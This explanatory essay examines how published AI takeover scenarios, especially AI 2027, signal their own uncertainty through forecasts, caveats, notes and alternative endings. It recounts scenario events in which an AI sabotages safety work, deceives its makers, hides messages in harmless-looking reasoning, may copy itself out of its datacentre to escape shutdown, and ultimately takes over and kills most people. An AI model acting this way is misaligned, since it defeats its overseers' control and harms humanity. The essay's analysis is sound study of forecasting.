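# How published AI takeover and AGI scenarios signal their own uncertainty

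## What are AI takeover and AGI scenarios, and what uncertainty do they carry?

An AI scenario is a step-by-step account of one way advanced artificial intelligence might arrive and what might follow. Most scenarios concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, and many continue to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. In an AI takeover scenario, the danger is that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, and often they do. Forecasters and researchers have published a number of scenarios since 2021, many of which date events to the month. The best known, *AI 2027*, drew about a million visitors in its first few weeks, according to Luisa Rodriguez of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

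A forecast is a statement of how likely a single event is, or of when someone expects it, that others can later check. An example is "a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030." A scenario combines dozens of events, usually without a probability for each, so readers have to work out how much confidence goes with each part.

### AI 2027 and its relatives

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them livelier. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents are clumsy in mid-2025, speed up its research on algorithms by half in early 2026 and automate coding by March 2027, a month after China steals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of one of its systems. Each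 generation of AI then does more of the work of building the next. By September 2027 a system named Agent-4 is better than every human at AI research and is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended. Researchers gather signs that it is sabotaging safety work, a whistleblower leaks their memo, and in October a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep using it. The story has two endings from this point. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and superintelligence arrives by December. A robot economy then spreads under a sham peace deal between the American and Chinese AIs, until in mid-2030 the AI that results from the deal kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months on a safer design, which works, and humans remain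 in control.

The forerunner of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander also credits L Rudolf L and Josh C with earlier concrete scenarios. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, published a follow-up, *AI 2040*, in July 2026.

Observers have not settled on a name for this kind of writing. Rodriguez calls *AI 2027* a "narrative forecast", while Kevin Frazier of the legal publication *Lawfare* introduced it as "a hypothetical narrative". The AI Futures Project describes the 2021 post as "an AI scenario forecast". The label matters because only a forecast can turn out to be wrong. Kokotajlo treats *AI 2027* as a forecast. When the writer Jasmine Sun asked him about the charge that it is just science fiction, he replied that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he had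 tried to guess what would actually happen. *AI 2040*, a later story by the same team, takes the same form, but Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) expressly present it as a recommendation and not a prediction. A reader cannot tell from the dates and the plot alone whether a scenario is meant as a prediction or a recommendation.

Scenario writing also has an older tradition, in which planners set several futures side by side. CFG, a European think tank, cites the energy scenarios of the oil company Shell and the socio-economic pathways that climate scientists use, and notes that *What 2026 Looks Like* differs from them in being a single detailed story. Readers can see that most of the futures in a set will not happen, but a single story needs another way to show them that it may not happen either.

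### Why tell a story at all

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* complains in its foreword that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and offers concreteness as the remedy. Someone who says that AI could become dangerous has committed to very little, but a prediction that one company will automate its coding by March 2027 can be publicly proven wrong, and others can measure by how much. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made such a measurement themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that quantitative indicators had moved at roughly 65% of the pace in the story, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

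Having to be concrete also makes the writers think more carefully. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-played simulations of how a crisis might unfold. It compares its work to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan, where nobody expects the game to match the war, but playing it raises questions that nobody had thought to ask. Lifland told Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that a story also gives critics something specific to disagree with and reaches a wide audience, who find it more real and pressing than an abstract argument.

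He acknowledged that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to be true, and that an author who does so will write down many things he considers improbable. For the large matters (the timeline, misalignment, the government's involvement), the team tried to give what it thought most likely. Much of the rest was detail that the story needed and that nobody on the team expected to come true as written. The story can also differ from the team's forecasts. The team finished much of its forecast of computing power early and used the numbers in the plot. Its forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast progress would be after that, came later. By then, moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a great deal of rewriting, so the team mostly left them where they were.

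### Four places to doubt

A reader may doubt a scenario's timing, the order of its events, its causal mechanism, or its outcome.

A scenario can predict an event correctly but get its date wrong. In his 2021 post, Kokotajlo had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI first beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Astral Codex Ten records that both happened earlier, in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which had not happened when Alexander checked in 2025. A predicted date is also unclear unless it is tied to a specific event. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi lists several things people mean when they talk about timelines, including the automation of AI research, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, visible takeover, and everyone's death. In the race ending, humans lose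 their last plausible chance of control around December 2027 but don't die until mid-2030.

Forecasters still disagree about the date in the title. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that an AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows the work much. Zvi puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

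The order of developments can matter more to a scenario's outcome than their dates. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's models begin to reason in strings of numbers that people cannot read, and only afterwards take over the research. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if AI automated research while still thinking in mostly honest English, people would notice misalignment far more easily and the story would be more hopeful.

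The plot of AI 2027 depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. AI 2027 tracks this speedup with a multiplier on the pace of algorithmic progress. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, meaning that a week of work with AI yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. It reaches 4 when AI automates coding and about 50 by September 2027. These numbers already allow for bottlenecks, which is why 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder raise the pace only fourfold. Someone who thinks that scarce chips, slow experiments or the messiness of real projects would hold the multiplier down much further is questioning the mechanism, so moving the story to 2032 would not answer their objection.

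The evidence on this point conflicts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter real tasks than *AI 2027* projected, and that the gap is widening. His figures mainly concern pace, and they bear on the mechanism only to the extent that the loop needs AI to carry out long research tasks by itself. Lifland and colleagues rely on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. They estimate that this puts the loop five months ahead of the scenario. However, METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, which is wide enough to allow quite different futures.

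Someone who accepts all of this may still doubt the ending. Lifland told Filan that he puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, since keeping them alive would take few of its resources. He said many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote a story in which it kills nearly everyone.

### What a long story costs

By the conjunction rule in probability theory, several events together can never be more probable than any one of them alone. Psychologists call the mistake of judging otherwise the conjunction fallacy. For example, an invented story might have ten steps, each with an 80% chance of coming true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A reader could reasonably expect each step to happen and still think there is about a 90% chance that at least one won't.

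The steps in an AI scenario are seldom independent, because they share causes. Whatever makes coding easy to automate will probably help automate research too. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and the world is equally likely to be fast, with each step having a 95% chance, or slow, with each having a 65% chance. A reader who doesn't know which world this is should give each step 80%. The whole scenario has a chance of about 60% in the fast world and about 1% in the slow one, which averages to 31%. Positive correlation nearly triples the scenario's chance, from the 11% it would have if the steps were independent, without making any single step more likely. If all ten steps either happened or failed together, the scenario's chance would be 80%, which is the upper limit because a scenario can't be more likely than any of its steps.

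The probability of the whole chain depends on whether each "80%" assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A chain's probability is always the probability of the first step, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given both, and so on. If each 80% is already conditional in this way, the figures include the correlation between steps and the answer is 11% again. Critics can therefore make a story look much too unlikely by multiplying stand-alone probabilities as if the steps were unrelated. But a story looks too likely if its author defends each step "given what came before" and never multiplies the probabilities.

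Lifland recalled giving the particular goals that the AIs acquire in *AI 2027* a probability of maybe 10% or 20%. By that estimate, the exact story can be no more probable than that, and other details, such as the spies, the leaked memo and the 6–4 vote, lower its probability further.

### Three strengths of claim

Whether such a low figure undermines an author's claim depends on how specific the claim is. The author may claim that this exact sequence of events will happen, that something like it will, or only that one of a broad class of outcomes will.

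The probabilities can differ enormously. In the ten-step story with independent steps, the exact sequence has a chance of 11%. If a future in which at least eight of the ten steps come true counts as resembling the story, the chance rises to 68%. For the broad class, imagine a thousand detailed futures, all equally likely and no two compatible, of which 600 end in AI takeover by one route or another. Each story is then a one-in-a-thousand shot, and takeover has a probability of 60%. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

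Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the best-known scenario, make claims of different strengths about it. In his launch post for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo hopes that the story will "rhyme with reality", which is a claim of resemblance. Lifland makes a broader claim about the ending. He considers the outcome overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned AIs. The biological weapon is merely the means the team happened to write down, so an objection to it would not refute his view.

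Showing that the exact story is improbable therefore does not refute the broad claim, because every exact story is improbable. But the story does not establish the broad claim either, because it describes only one member of the class. Estimating how many other possible futures belong to the class requires separate arguments, for example about how training shapes an AI's goals or how governments behave in a race. The author also needs to state beforehand which departures from the story would count as failure, because otherwise almost any future with powerful AI could be said to resemble it.

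### The most likely year and the middle year

The year in a title raises a related difficulty, because there is more than one way to reduce a spread of possible dates to a single year. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. An invented distribution for the arrival of AGI shows how far apart they can lie:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
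|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45%, spread thinly | – |

The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, because the cumulative probability first passes 50% during that year. Someone with these beliefs could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 70% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of it. The median is later than the mode because the early possibilities are concentrated in a few years, while the later ones are spread over decades. The average date would not be a useful summary, because it has no finite value if there is any chance that AGI never arrives.

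*AI 2027* depicts something like its authors' mode, as Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge in a footnote, and their medians were later.

Choosing the most likely option at every step can produce an unlikely plot. Lifland gives the example of a world in which each month has a 3% chance of some wildly surprising event. The best guess for any given month is that no such event happens, so a writer who always follows the best guess will write a story without surprises. But the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three, so that story is probably wrong. Lifland suspects that the team erred in this direction and should have included more upheavals, though he recognized that each one would have been very unlikely in its details and that critics would have seized on it.

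## How does AI 2027 tell readers what it is unsure of?

*AI 2027* states its doubts in the foreword, in expandable boxes between passages of the story, in numbered notes and on separate pages of its website. Some concern the whole project, and others concern a single detail, such as the type of contract between OpenBrain and the Pentagon. Few include a number, and someone who reads only the story will miss most of them.

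### The foreword

The foreword opens with an unhedged prediction that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project then presents the scenario as its "best guess" about what that might look like. The plainest caveat comes a little further down, in a subordinate clause, when the team says it tried to be as concrete as possible "even though this means depicting one of many possible futures".

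In its foreword, AI 2027 calls its own task impossible. It compares predicting superhuman AI in 2027 to predicting the course of a third world war that year, and adds that AI would depart even further from past cases. In his recommendation of the scenario, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says that nobody has a crystal ball.

These warnings apply to the scenario as a whole, so they prepare readers for mistakes but don't help them guess where the mistakes will be. Someone who has read only that the task is impossible has no reason to trust the chapter on mid-2026 more than the account of 2030, although the authors trust it far more.

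A forecaster may use "best guess" to mean the most likely of many detailed futures, even if that future is improbable. In everyday speech, someone whose best guess is that a train will arrive at six expects it at about six. Kokotajlo and Lifland correct the everyday reading in the first numbered note, which is attached to this phrase. They write that the story is near the authors' mode, that the authors' medians for AGI are "somewhat longer", and that the authors disagree among themselves. In November 2025 the team also added the point about the medians to the main text of the foreword.

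The correction is hard to use, though, because AI 2027 doesn't define "mode" and "somewhat" could mean one year or five. Much further down the page, AI 2027 shows the size of the gap for one milestone, the superhuman coder, which is an AI that can do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer, only faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain has one in March 2027, while Lifland's median forecast at publication was 2030, according to a remark that the team added to a box in December 2025.

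The foreword also says, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." In context, this explains the team's motives. They have just denied that the scenario is a recommendation, and Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that some writers mix prediction with advocacy in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, whereas they hope their story will not come true. The team can have this goal and still expect to get things wrong. But the foreword also lists credentials. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was "surprisingly successful", with a list of correct predictions, although it got many things wrong. Because these reasons for trust are specific and the reasons for doubt are general, a reader could easily give the story more credit than the team does.

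### The boxes

The most informative caveat in AI 2027 is in a box at the end of the 2026 chapters, titled "Why our uncertainty increases substantially beyond 2026". There the AI Futures Project calls its forecast up to that point substantially better grounded than what follows. One reason is that 2026 is nearer. The other is that for 2025 and 2026 the team mostly extended straight lines for computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, so the team had to guess how far the lines would bend upwards.

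In the story's 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at everything. The box also says that this pace is roughly the team's median guess, and that the team considers it plausible that the change could happen up to about five times slower or faster. If the change began in January 2027, it could therefore be over by mid-March or last until the end of 2031. Either would make the story very different, since the government would hardly have time to set up a committee or argue over a vote in the fast case, and a presidential election and most of another term would go by before AI surpassed everyone in the slow one.

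A reader still can't tell how likely those extremes are, because "plausible" could mean one chance in four or one in forty. The range also applies only to the pace of the change, not its starting date. Someone who reads only the box may well conclude that the authors consider 2027 an even bet, but only the pace is their median estimate, and the date is something like a mode. In another note, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that if the superhuman coder arrived later, they would expect every later stage to take longer too, since difficulty early on suggests more difficulty ahead. A reader who moves the coder to 2030 should therefore also slow down the rest of the story.

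The team explains how it dated the later milestones in a box in the September 2027 chapter. For each step, from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher and on to superintelligence, it estimated how long humans alone would need, then shortened that time to account for AI help. The box shows a range of possible results, and the team calls its uncertainty about them substantial. The story gives each milestone a single month: March, August, November and December 2027.

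Other boxes address uncertainty about how events would happen. For example, the plot relies on models that reason in strings of numbers, and the AI Futures Project offers two alternatives in case companies never build them. Models might think in an artificial language that people find hard to read, or training might make their English reasoning look harmless while they use it to pass messages to one another. This kind of caveat is useful because readers learn which detail could be wrong without undermining the rest of the plot.

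AI 2027 admits to "a lot of uncertainty" about what an early AGI would want and finds no consensus in the literature. It still describes one hypothesis in seven stages, explaining that the project requires concreteness.

Another box appears in October 2027, just before the story splits into its two endings. In it, the team explains that it is now guessing at the strategy of AI systems that outperform the best humans in most fields, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. This caveat about guessing applies to everything that follows, including the takeover. The team adds that it is not particularly attached to this version and invites readers to write their own from wherever they think the story first goes wrong.

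The endings have boxes too, which the PDF edition prints as appendices. In one of them, the AI Futures Project explains that it wasn't sure whether even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into anything, so it left that power out. Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 builds, wins over officials through ordinary lobbying and office politics. The team thinks the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist. Leaving out the doubtful power makes the story more likely, which a warning alone would not do. But readers who skip the box can't know about this doubt, because the story doesn't show what was left out.

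In another appendix, on how fast a robot economy could double in size, AI 2027 compares this question to asking the inventors of the steam engine how long a modern car factory would take to produce its own weight in cars.

### The notes

AI 2027's website lists 183 notes, and the authors express doubt in 11 of them. A note counts as doubtful here if the authors, speaking for themselves, call a claim uncertain, disputed or possibly wrong, or call a different outcome plausible. About 90 of the other notes are technical, meaning that they mainly explain or quantify AI systems, chips, computer security or machinery, or point to research on them. The remaining 80 or so cover politics, plot, terminology and the authors' credentials. The border between technical notes and the rest is blurry, so another reader might count ten more or ten fewer. In about a dozen notes besides the 11, the authors soften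 a claim without quite doubting it, for instance by calling "human-level" learning efficiency a rough concept. Including those would bring the doubtful notes to about one in eight.

Eight of the 11 notes that express doubt are among the 95 that come before the endings. The endings have 88 notes, of which only three express doubt, and two of those have identical wording. All three concern the speed of research or of turning existing factories into robot factories, not whether an event would happen at all. Notes expressing doubt are therefore rarer in the part where the authors say they are guessing at the moves of a superior player. They may have felt that the October box covered everything after it.

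AI 2027's technical notes show the work behind its figures. For China in mid-2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland add up a year's growth in computing power as the equivalent of 450,000 Nvidia H100 chips from smuggling, 800,000 from domestic production and 250,000 from legal imports. A specialist can check and dispute each figure, but none has a range, so a layperson may take the precision for confidence.

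Note 41 is the clearest example of AI 2027 marking a detail as arbitrary. When the Department of Defense begins to work with OpenBrain in late 2026, AI 2027 names the type of contract and its priority rating. It then says that it is "not at all confident" that this is the most likely way to finance such a collaboration, and that it chose something specific to be concrete. Readers know which detail to discount. But AI 2027 doesn't repeat the warning when the contract reappears. In October 2027 the government amends the same contract to set up the oversight committee that will decide what happens to Agent-4, and AI 2027 refers to the contract as fact in note 98.

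In its box on goals, AI 2027 describes Agent-4 as having almost no concern for what humans want. In note 83, Kokotajlo and Lifland remark that they keep saying they are uncertain about lots of things, and that they are uncertain about this too. They consider it "quite plausible" that Agent-4 would care about people to some extent. This doubt affects whether humanity survives the race ending, because an AI that cared even a little might spare people. Visitors to the website have to open the box and then the note to read it.

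The other is note 90, attached to the sentence "It gets caught." Kokotajlo and Lifland think it "very plausible" that nobody would notice Agent-4's sabotage, because the AI is already somewhat better than humans at the relevant work and they don't know how much effort or expertise a real company would devote to looking. They are also unsure how much deception the AI would need. If nobody caught it, there would be no memo to leak and no evidence for a committee to vote on, so the story could not branch where it does. No other note casts doubt on an event that so much of the plot depends on.

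AI 2027 also discusses an alternative that it rejected. In many earlier takeover stories, a misaligned AI breaks out of its datacentre. In note 89, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they think this is possible but not the most likely course, because the AI would risk more than it would gain. They then concede that they could be wrong and list three reasons why an AI might try it anyway. This is more useful than a bare "we are uncertain", because a reader who finds the three reasons convincing knows which part of the story to change.

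In shorter notes, AI 2027 describes some of its account of what goes on inside neural networks as speculation on a "terribly controversial and confusing" subject. It calls the fourfold speedup from automated coding an uncertain best guess. It also notes controversy over the common claim that AI needs far more data and computing power than people do to learn the same things.

### Doubt inside the story

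Many characters in AI 2027 are uncertain about the AIs. OpenBrain's safety team can't tell whether Agent-3 has learned to be honest or has become better at lying. Its executives argue that the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive, and the President wonders whether the AIs are really on his side. Early on, the narrator also says that training will "hopefully" make the AI helpful, harmless and honest. AI 2027 explains in a box that it keeps using that word because a company can write down how its AI should behave but has no way to check whether the training worked.

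The narrator soon knows more than the characters do. In the September 2027 chapter, the narrator states outright that Agent-4, like all its predecessors, is misaligned. At the start of the race ending, the narrator confirms that the problem was real and that the quick fixes failed. Someone who reads only the story therefore learns one of its main warnings, that people may be unable to verify whether an AI is safe. But they don't learn that the authors are unsure whether such an AI would be so indifferent to humans, or whether anybody would catch it.

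### Supplements, bets and bounties

On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project explains that its tabletop exercise begins in April 2027 because this is the last period in the scenario that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". By then in the scenario, a company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen an AI model's weights. The team thought it unlikely that a government would intervene in a major way before anyone automated research engineering, or that any AI company's security would soon be good enough to keep China out. After April, it expects governments to consider extreme moves. Research run almost entirely by AI, Agent-4's sabotage, the leak, the vote and both endings all come after that month.

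"Robust" makes better sense as a claim that whenever a superhuman coder arrives, the race with China and the poor security will probably look much like this. It can hardly refer to the date. Lifland's median for such a coder was 2030, so he thought it more likely than not that nobody would have one by April 2027. The box at the end of 2026 puts the start of greater uncertainty a few months earlier, and for a different reason, because the trends become hard to extend. A reader of both could reasonably treat 2025 and 2026 as a forecast, early 2027 as a sketch of likely conditions, and the rest as one illustration among many.

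The website also has research supplements on timelines, the speed of progress after the superhuman coder, computing power, AI goals and security. They contain much of the reasoning and many of the probability distributions that the story leaves out. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed independent forecasts to the work on timelines, speed of progress and revenue. Sixteen of the notes cite a supplement, with seven citing the one on computing power, four security, three speed and two timelines. None cites the supplement on AI goals, which the team mentions only in boxes, although an AI takeover depends above all on the AI's goals.

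The AI Futures Project also pays $100 to anyone who finds an error in its work, and at least $250 to anyone who changes the team's mind on an important forecast enough that it would have written the scenario substantially differently. It offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario and lists three existing ones that would have met its standard. This last offer fits the foreword's remark about many possible futures, since other scenarios can show readers some of them.

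Such payments show that the authors expect to have made mistakes and want to hear about them, but not how much they doubt the story. A team that was 95% sure of its forecast could offer the same $100 as one that was 20% sure.

The AI Futures Project also says it would love to find a bet with anyone who disagrees about a forecast. A critic could learn more from a bet than from a bounty, because the two sides have to agree on odds. If the authors bet at even odds that an event would happen by a certain date, they would presumably consider it at least 50% likely. But the general invitation includes no odds, so other readers can't infer any probabilities from it.

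### The website and the PDF

A visitor to the website who opens no boxes or notes still sees "best guess" and "one of many possible futures" at the top and, since November 2025, the remark that the authors' medians were later than 2027. The visitor can also read in the titles of two closed boxes that the authors' uncertainty grows after 2026 and again in October 2027. One chart of OpenBrain's computing power labels its 2024 figures an estimate and its 2027 figures a projection. Otherwise the story gives single values, such as revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and a public approval rating of minus 35% in July 2027. This visitor does not see the factor of five, Lifland's median of 2030 for the superhuman coder or the comparison with chess.

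The PDF edition has a different foreword, in which the AI Futures Project warns that it "won't be right about everything" and that "much of this is guesswork". These warnings are blunter than anything in the website's foreword. The project also calls the scenario plausible, a weaker claim than the website's "best guess". It then partly offsets this modesty by describing an immense amount of research and "an excellent track record in forecasting, especially on AI".

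The PDF's foreword has no notes, so it leaves out the website's sentence about the authors' medians. The warning against dismissing superintelligence as hype, a note on the website, is in the main text of the PDF. Readers of the PDF's foreword learn that the authors are guessing, but not that the authors put most of the probability on dates later than those in the story.

In the rest of the PDF, the notes appear in the margins or at the foot of the page, where readers see them without doing anything. This makes doubts in the notes easier to find than on the website. Doubts in the boxes are further from the story, because in the PDF the boxes are appendices and the story has only a line referring to each.

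| Doubt | Website | PDF |
|---|---|---|
| The story is one of many possible futures | Foreword | Not in the foreword |
| Much of the scenario is guesswork | Not in the foreword | Foreword |
| The authors' medians for AGI are later than the story | First note to the foreword; since November 2025 also its main text | Not in the foreword |
| The gains of 2027 could come up to about five times slower or faster | Box | Appendix |
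| Nobody might catch Agent-4 | Note | Foot of the page |
| Agent-4 might care about people | Note inside a box | Foot of a page in an appendix |

The two editions also give different, technically detailed accounts of how the thieves who steal Agent-2's weights get past the encryption. The change doesn't affect the plot, which suggests that this detail, like the contract in note 41, was there for concreteness, but a reader would have to compare the editions to notice.

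Since publication, the team has added dated remarks to the website that are not in the PDF, including the November 2025 one in the foreword. In July 2025 it reported there that updates to its forecast had made the median date for the superhuman coder a year and a half later, though it still considered 2027 a serious possibility. The corresponding appendix of the PDF states only that all the forecasters considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

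## What do alternative endings say about probability?

*AI 2027* splits in October 2027, when the oversight committee must decide what to do about Agent-4, and readers choose between two endings. The split shows that the authors consider the outcome open and think people could still affect it at that point, but it doesn't show how likely either ending is.

Both endings of AI 2027 follow from the same events: a superhuman coder in March 2027, a theft by China, a misaligned Agent-4 and a leaked memo. Including two endings therefore doesn't make anything before the split look uncertain.

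Suppose an author thinks there is a 30% chance that the world ever reaches a decision like the committee's and that, if it does, there is a 70% chance of racing ahead and a 30% chance of slowing down. The race ending then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, and the slowdown ending has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The remaining 70% covers futures that the story doesn't show. A reader who sees two endings could easily guess 50% for each. To make a better estimate, the reader would need the chance of reaching the decision and the chance of each choice, and the story gives neither.

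### How the two endings came about

The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first. The team drafted the scenario one period at a time, choosing what seemed most plausible at each step without aiming for a particular outcome. When it reached an end, it scrapped the draft and repeated the process. It wrote the slowdown ending afterwards to also show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

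The team chose the outcome of the slowdown ending first, then asked what would most likely leave humans in control given the same situation, including the misalignment and the concentration of power. In *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland call this ending more difficult overall because they had to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult starting point.

The race ending is the team's best guess about what would happen next, whereas the slowdown is its best guess about how things would go well if they did. The most likely route to a good outcome can still be very unlikely. Suppose the story has 1,000 equally likely continuations, of which 100 leave humans in control, and 20 of those 100 resemble the slowdown, more than resemble any other good ending. The slowdown would then be the most likely way for things to go well, but its probability would be only 2%. An author might write the same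 ending if 900 of the 1,000 continuations were good. Readers can therefore infer from the team's explanation that the team considers the race ending more plausible, but not how much more.

The committee's 6–4 vote in the race ending shows how divided an invented committee is, not how likely that ending is. Two members changing their minds would have reversed the decision, but an author could be 95% sure that such a committee would press on and still expect four of its ten members to object.

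The website colours the race ending red and the slowdown ending green, but these colours don't indicate probability either. Some readers took them as a policy recommendation. The team does think slowing down is the better choice at that point, but it rejects many of the later decisions in both endings and warns in a box that the slowdown is not a roadmap.

The team also tried to write an ending closer to what it would recommend. In it, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop after finding strong evidence of misalignment. The two countries sign a treaty to pause work on smarter-than-human AI and spend one to 20 years, or longer, learning how to make it safe. The team struggled to make this ending feel realistic. The endings readers see therefore depend partly on what writers can turn into a convincing story, and a future that is hard to narrate isn't necessarily improbable.

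### How much luck the slowdown needs

A lot has to go right in AI 2027's slowdown ending. OpenBrain gives up a few months of its lead to build Safer-1, a model that reasons in readable English. It needs help from Agent-4, which it distrusts, because unassisted humans can no longer keep up with the research. The heads of rival American companies let the government merge their computing power into OpenBrain's project and accept token payments instead of suing. To get to the next model, Safer-2, researchers train many misaligned models, catch each one by reading its reasoning and try again. The United States must then reach a deal with China while each country is trying to sabotage the other's AI. Finally, the committee that controls the AIs must not restrict the public's access to honest AI, even though doing so would let the committee hide how much power it has.

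The team acknowledges this in a reminder inside the ending, where it calls its alignment assumptions optimistic and attributes the good outcome partly to luck.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the race ending the only realistic one of the two in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, where he was writing for himself and not for the institute. He says that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He acknowledges that AI 2027's authors didn't intend it to be realistic, but suspects that he finds it even less realistic than they do. He doesn't object to what he calls exercises in hope as long as the author labels them clearly, and he has written one himself.

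One of Harms's objections is that Agent-4 would escape before the committee meets. In the story, it stays in its datacentre because it has no reason to risk an escape. Harms replies that the slowdown is a reason. An AI that had read *AI 2027* on the internet would know that a committee might shut it down, so it would copy itself elsewhere in advance. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede in their notes that an escape is possible. If Harms is right, the vote matters much less, because the committee can switch off only the copies it knows about. The flaw would then be in the part of the story that both endings share, so choosing the other ending would not fix it.

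His other objections are political. He doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, since leaders used to managing people would ask for better oversight rather than a different kind of mind. If one country went back to older models, he expects the other to overtake it. If both did, he expects enthusiasts to take the newer models to a third country and continue there. He thinks only a worldwide moratorium would be likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve. He also finds it implausible that American politics would stay so nonpartisan before an election.

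These objections vary in strength. The argument about escape follows from the story's description of Agent-4 as a capable planner that wants to preserve itself as a collective. The claims about what particular politicians would do are much harder to assess, and Harms says his doubt about the leaders isn't a firm point of disagreement.

Harms also disagrees with many details of the race ending. He expects events to happen somewhat later and doubts that the AI would need a biological weapon. But he thinks the result would be the same despite these differences, whereas a single failure could ruin the slowdown. This asymmetry depends on his view that AI will be misaligned by default. Someone who expects ordinary training to produce mostly well-behaved AI would see many routes to a good future and only a few to takeover. Two endings can't settle this dispute, because it is about how common each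 kind of ending is.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi compares the slowdown to a hail mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. In his view, the authors made things turn out well to show that a good outcome is possible in theory. An ending can show this if its steps are consistent, but the probability of a good outcome could still be 1% or 60%.

### Branches that readers don't see

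While writing *AI 2027*, the team explored many other branches. David Abecassis, who contributed early ideas and feedback, wrote his own branch, and the AI Futures Project links to it in the acknowledgements on its *About Us* page. Readers who go straight from the story to one of the two endings won't learn about his branch.

The story also has no ending for people who reject its premises. Agent-4 is already misaligned when the committee meets, so neither ending shows what would have happened if ordinary training had worked. In a note to the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that most people at the leading AI companies are arguably aiming for something like the race ending, but with AIs that were never misaligned. They gather from conversations with such people that most don't think they will need to slow down at all. A third ending, in which the company races ahead and its AI turns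 out to be loyal, would have represented this view. The story also has no ending in which progress stalls in 2026, because it doesn't branch until October 2027.

The team's tabletop exercises produced a wider range of outcomes. The team reports on its *About Us* page that it has run more than 30 exercises. In each one, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out the development of AGI. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

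Most of the wargames end with superintelligence. In some, the governments pay too little attention and lose power to the leading company. The AI sometimes does what people intend and is sometimes misaligned. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China invades Taiwan in some, and a few escalate into a third world war. The games also allow for more competition than the story does. Harms objected that *AI 2027* treats the American companies as one clear leader with rivals months behind. In a reply to *Thoughts on AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong, a member of the *AI 2027* team said that its wargames don't lump the companies together, and that the race had turned out closer than he had realised.

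"Sometimes" and "a few" are still vague, and Harms asked Kokotajlo to compile statistics from his notes. Such figures would show how often the team's own games had led to something like either ending. Like the endings themselves, they wouldn't show how likely either outcome is in the real world. With only 30 games, chance alone creates a large margin of error, about 18 percentage points in either direction if takeover had happened in 15 of them. More games would shrink this margin, but the results would still depend on the rules, the players and the starting point, which is always the scenario's April 2027.

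### Five scenarios with ten endings

In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published *The future of AI*, which has five main scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ from near the beginning, mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario begins with a list of assumptions.

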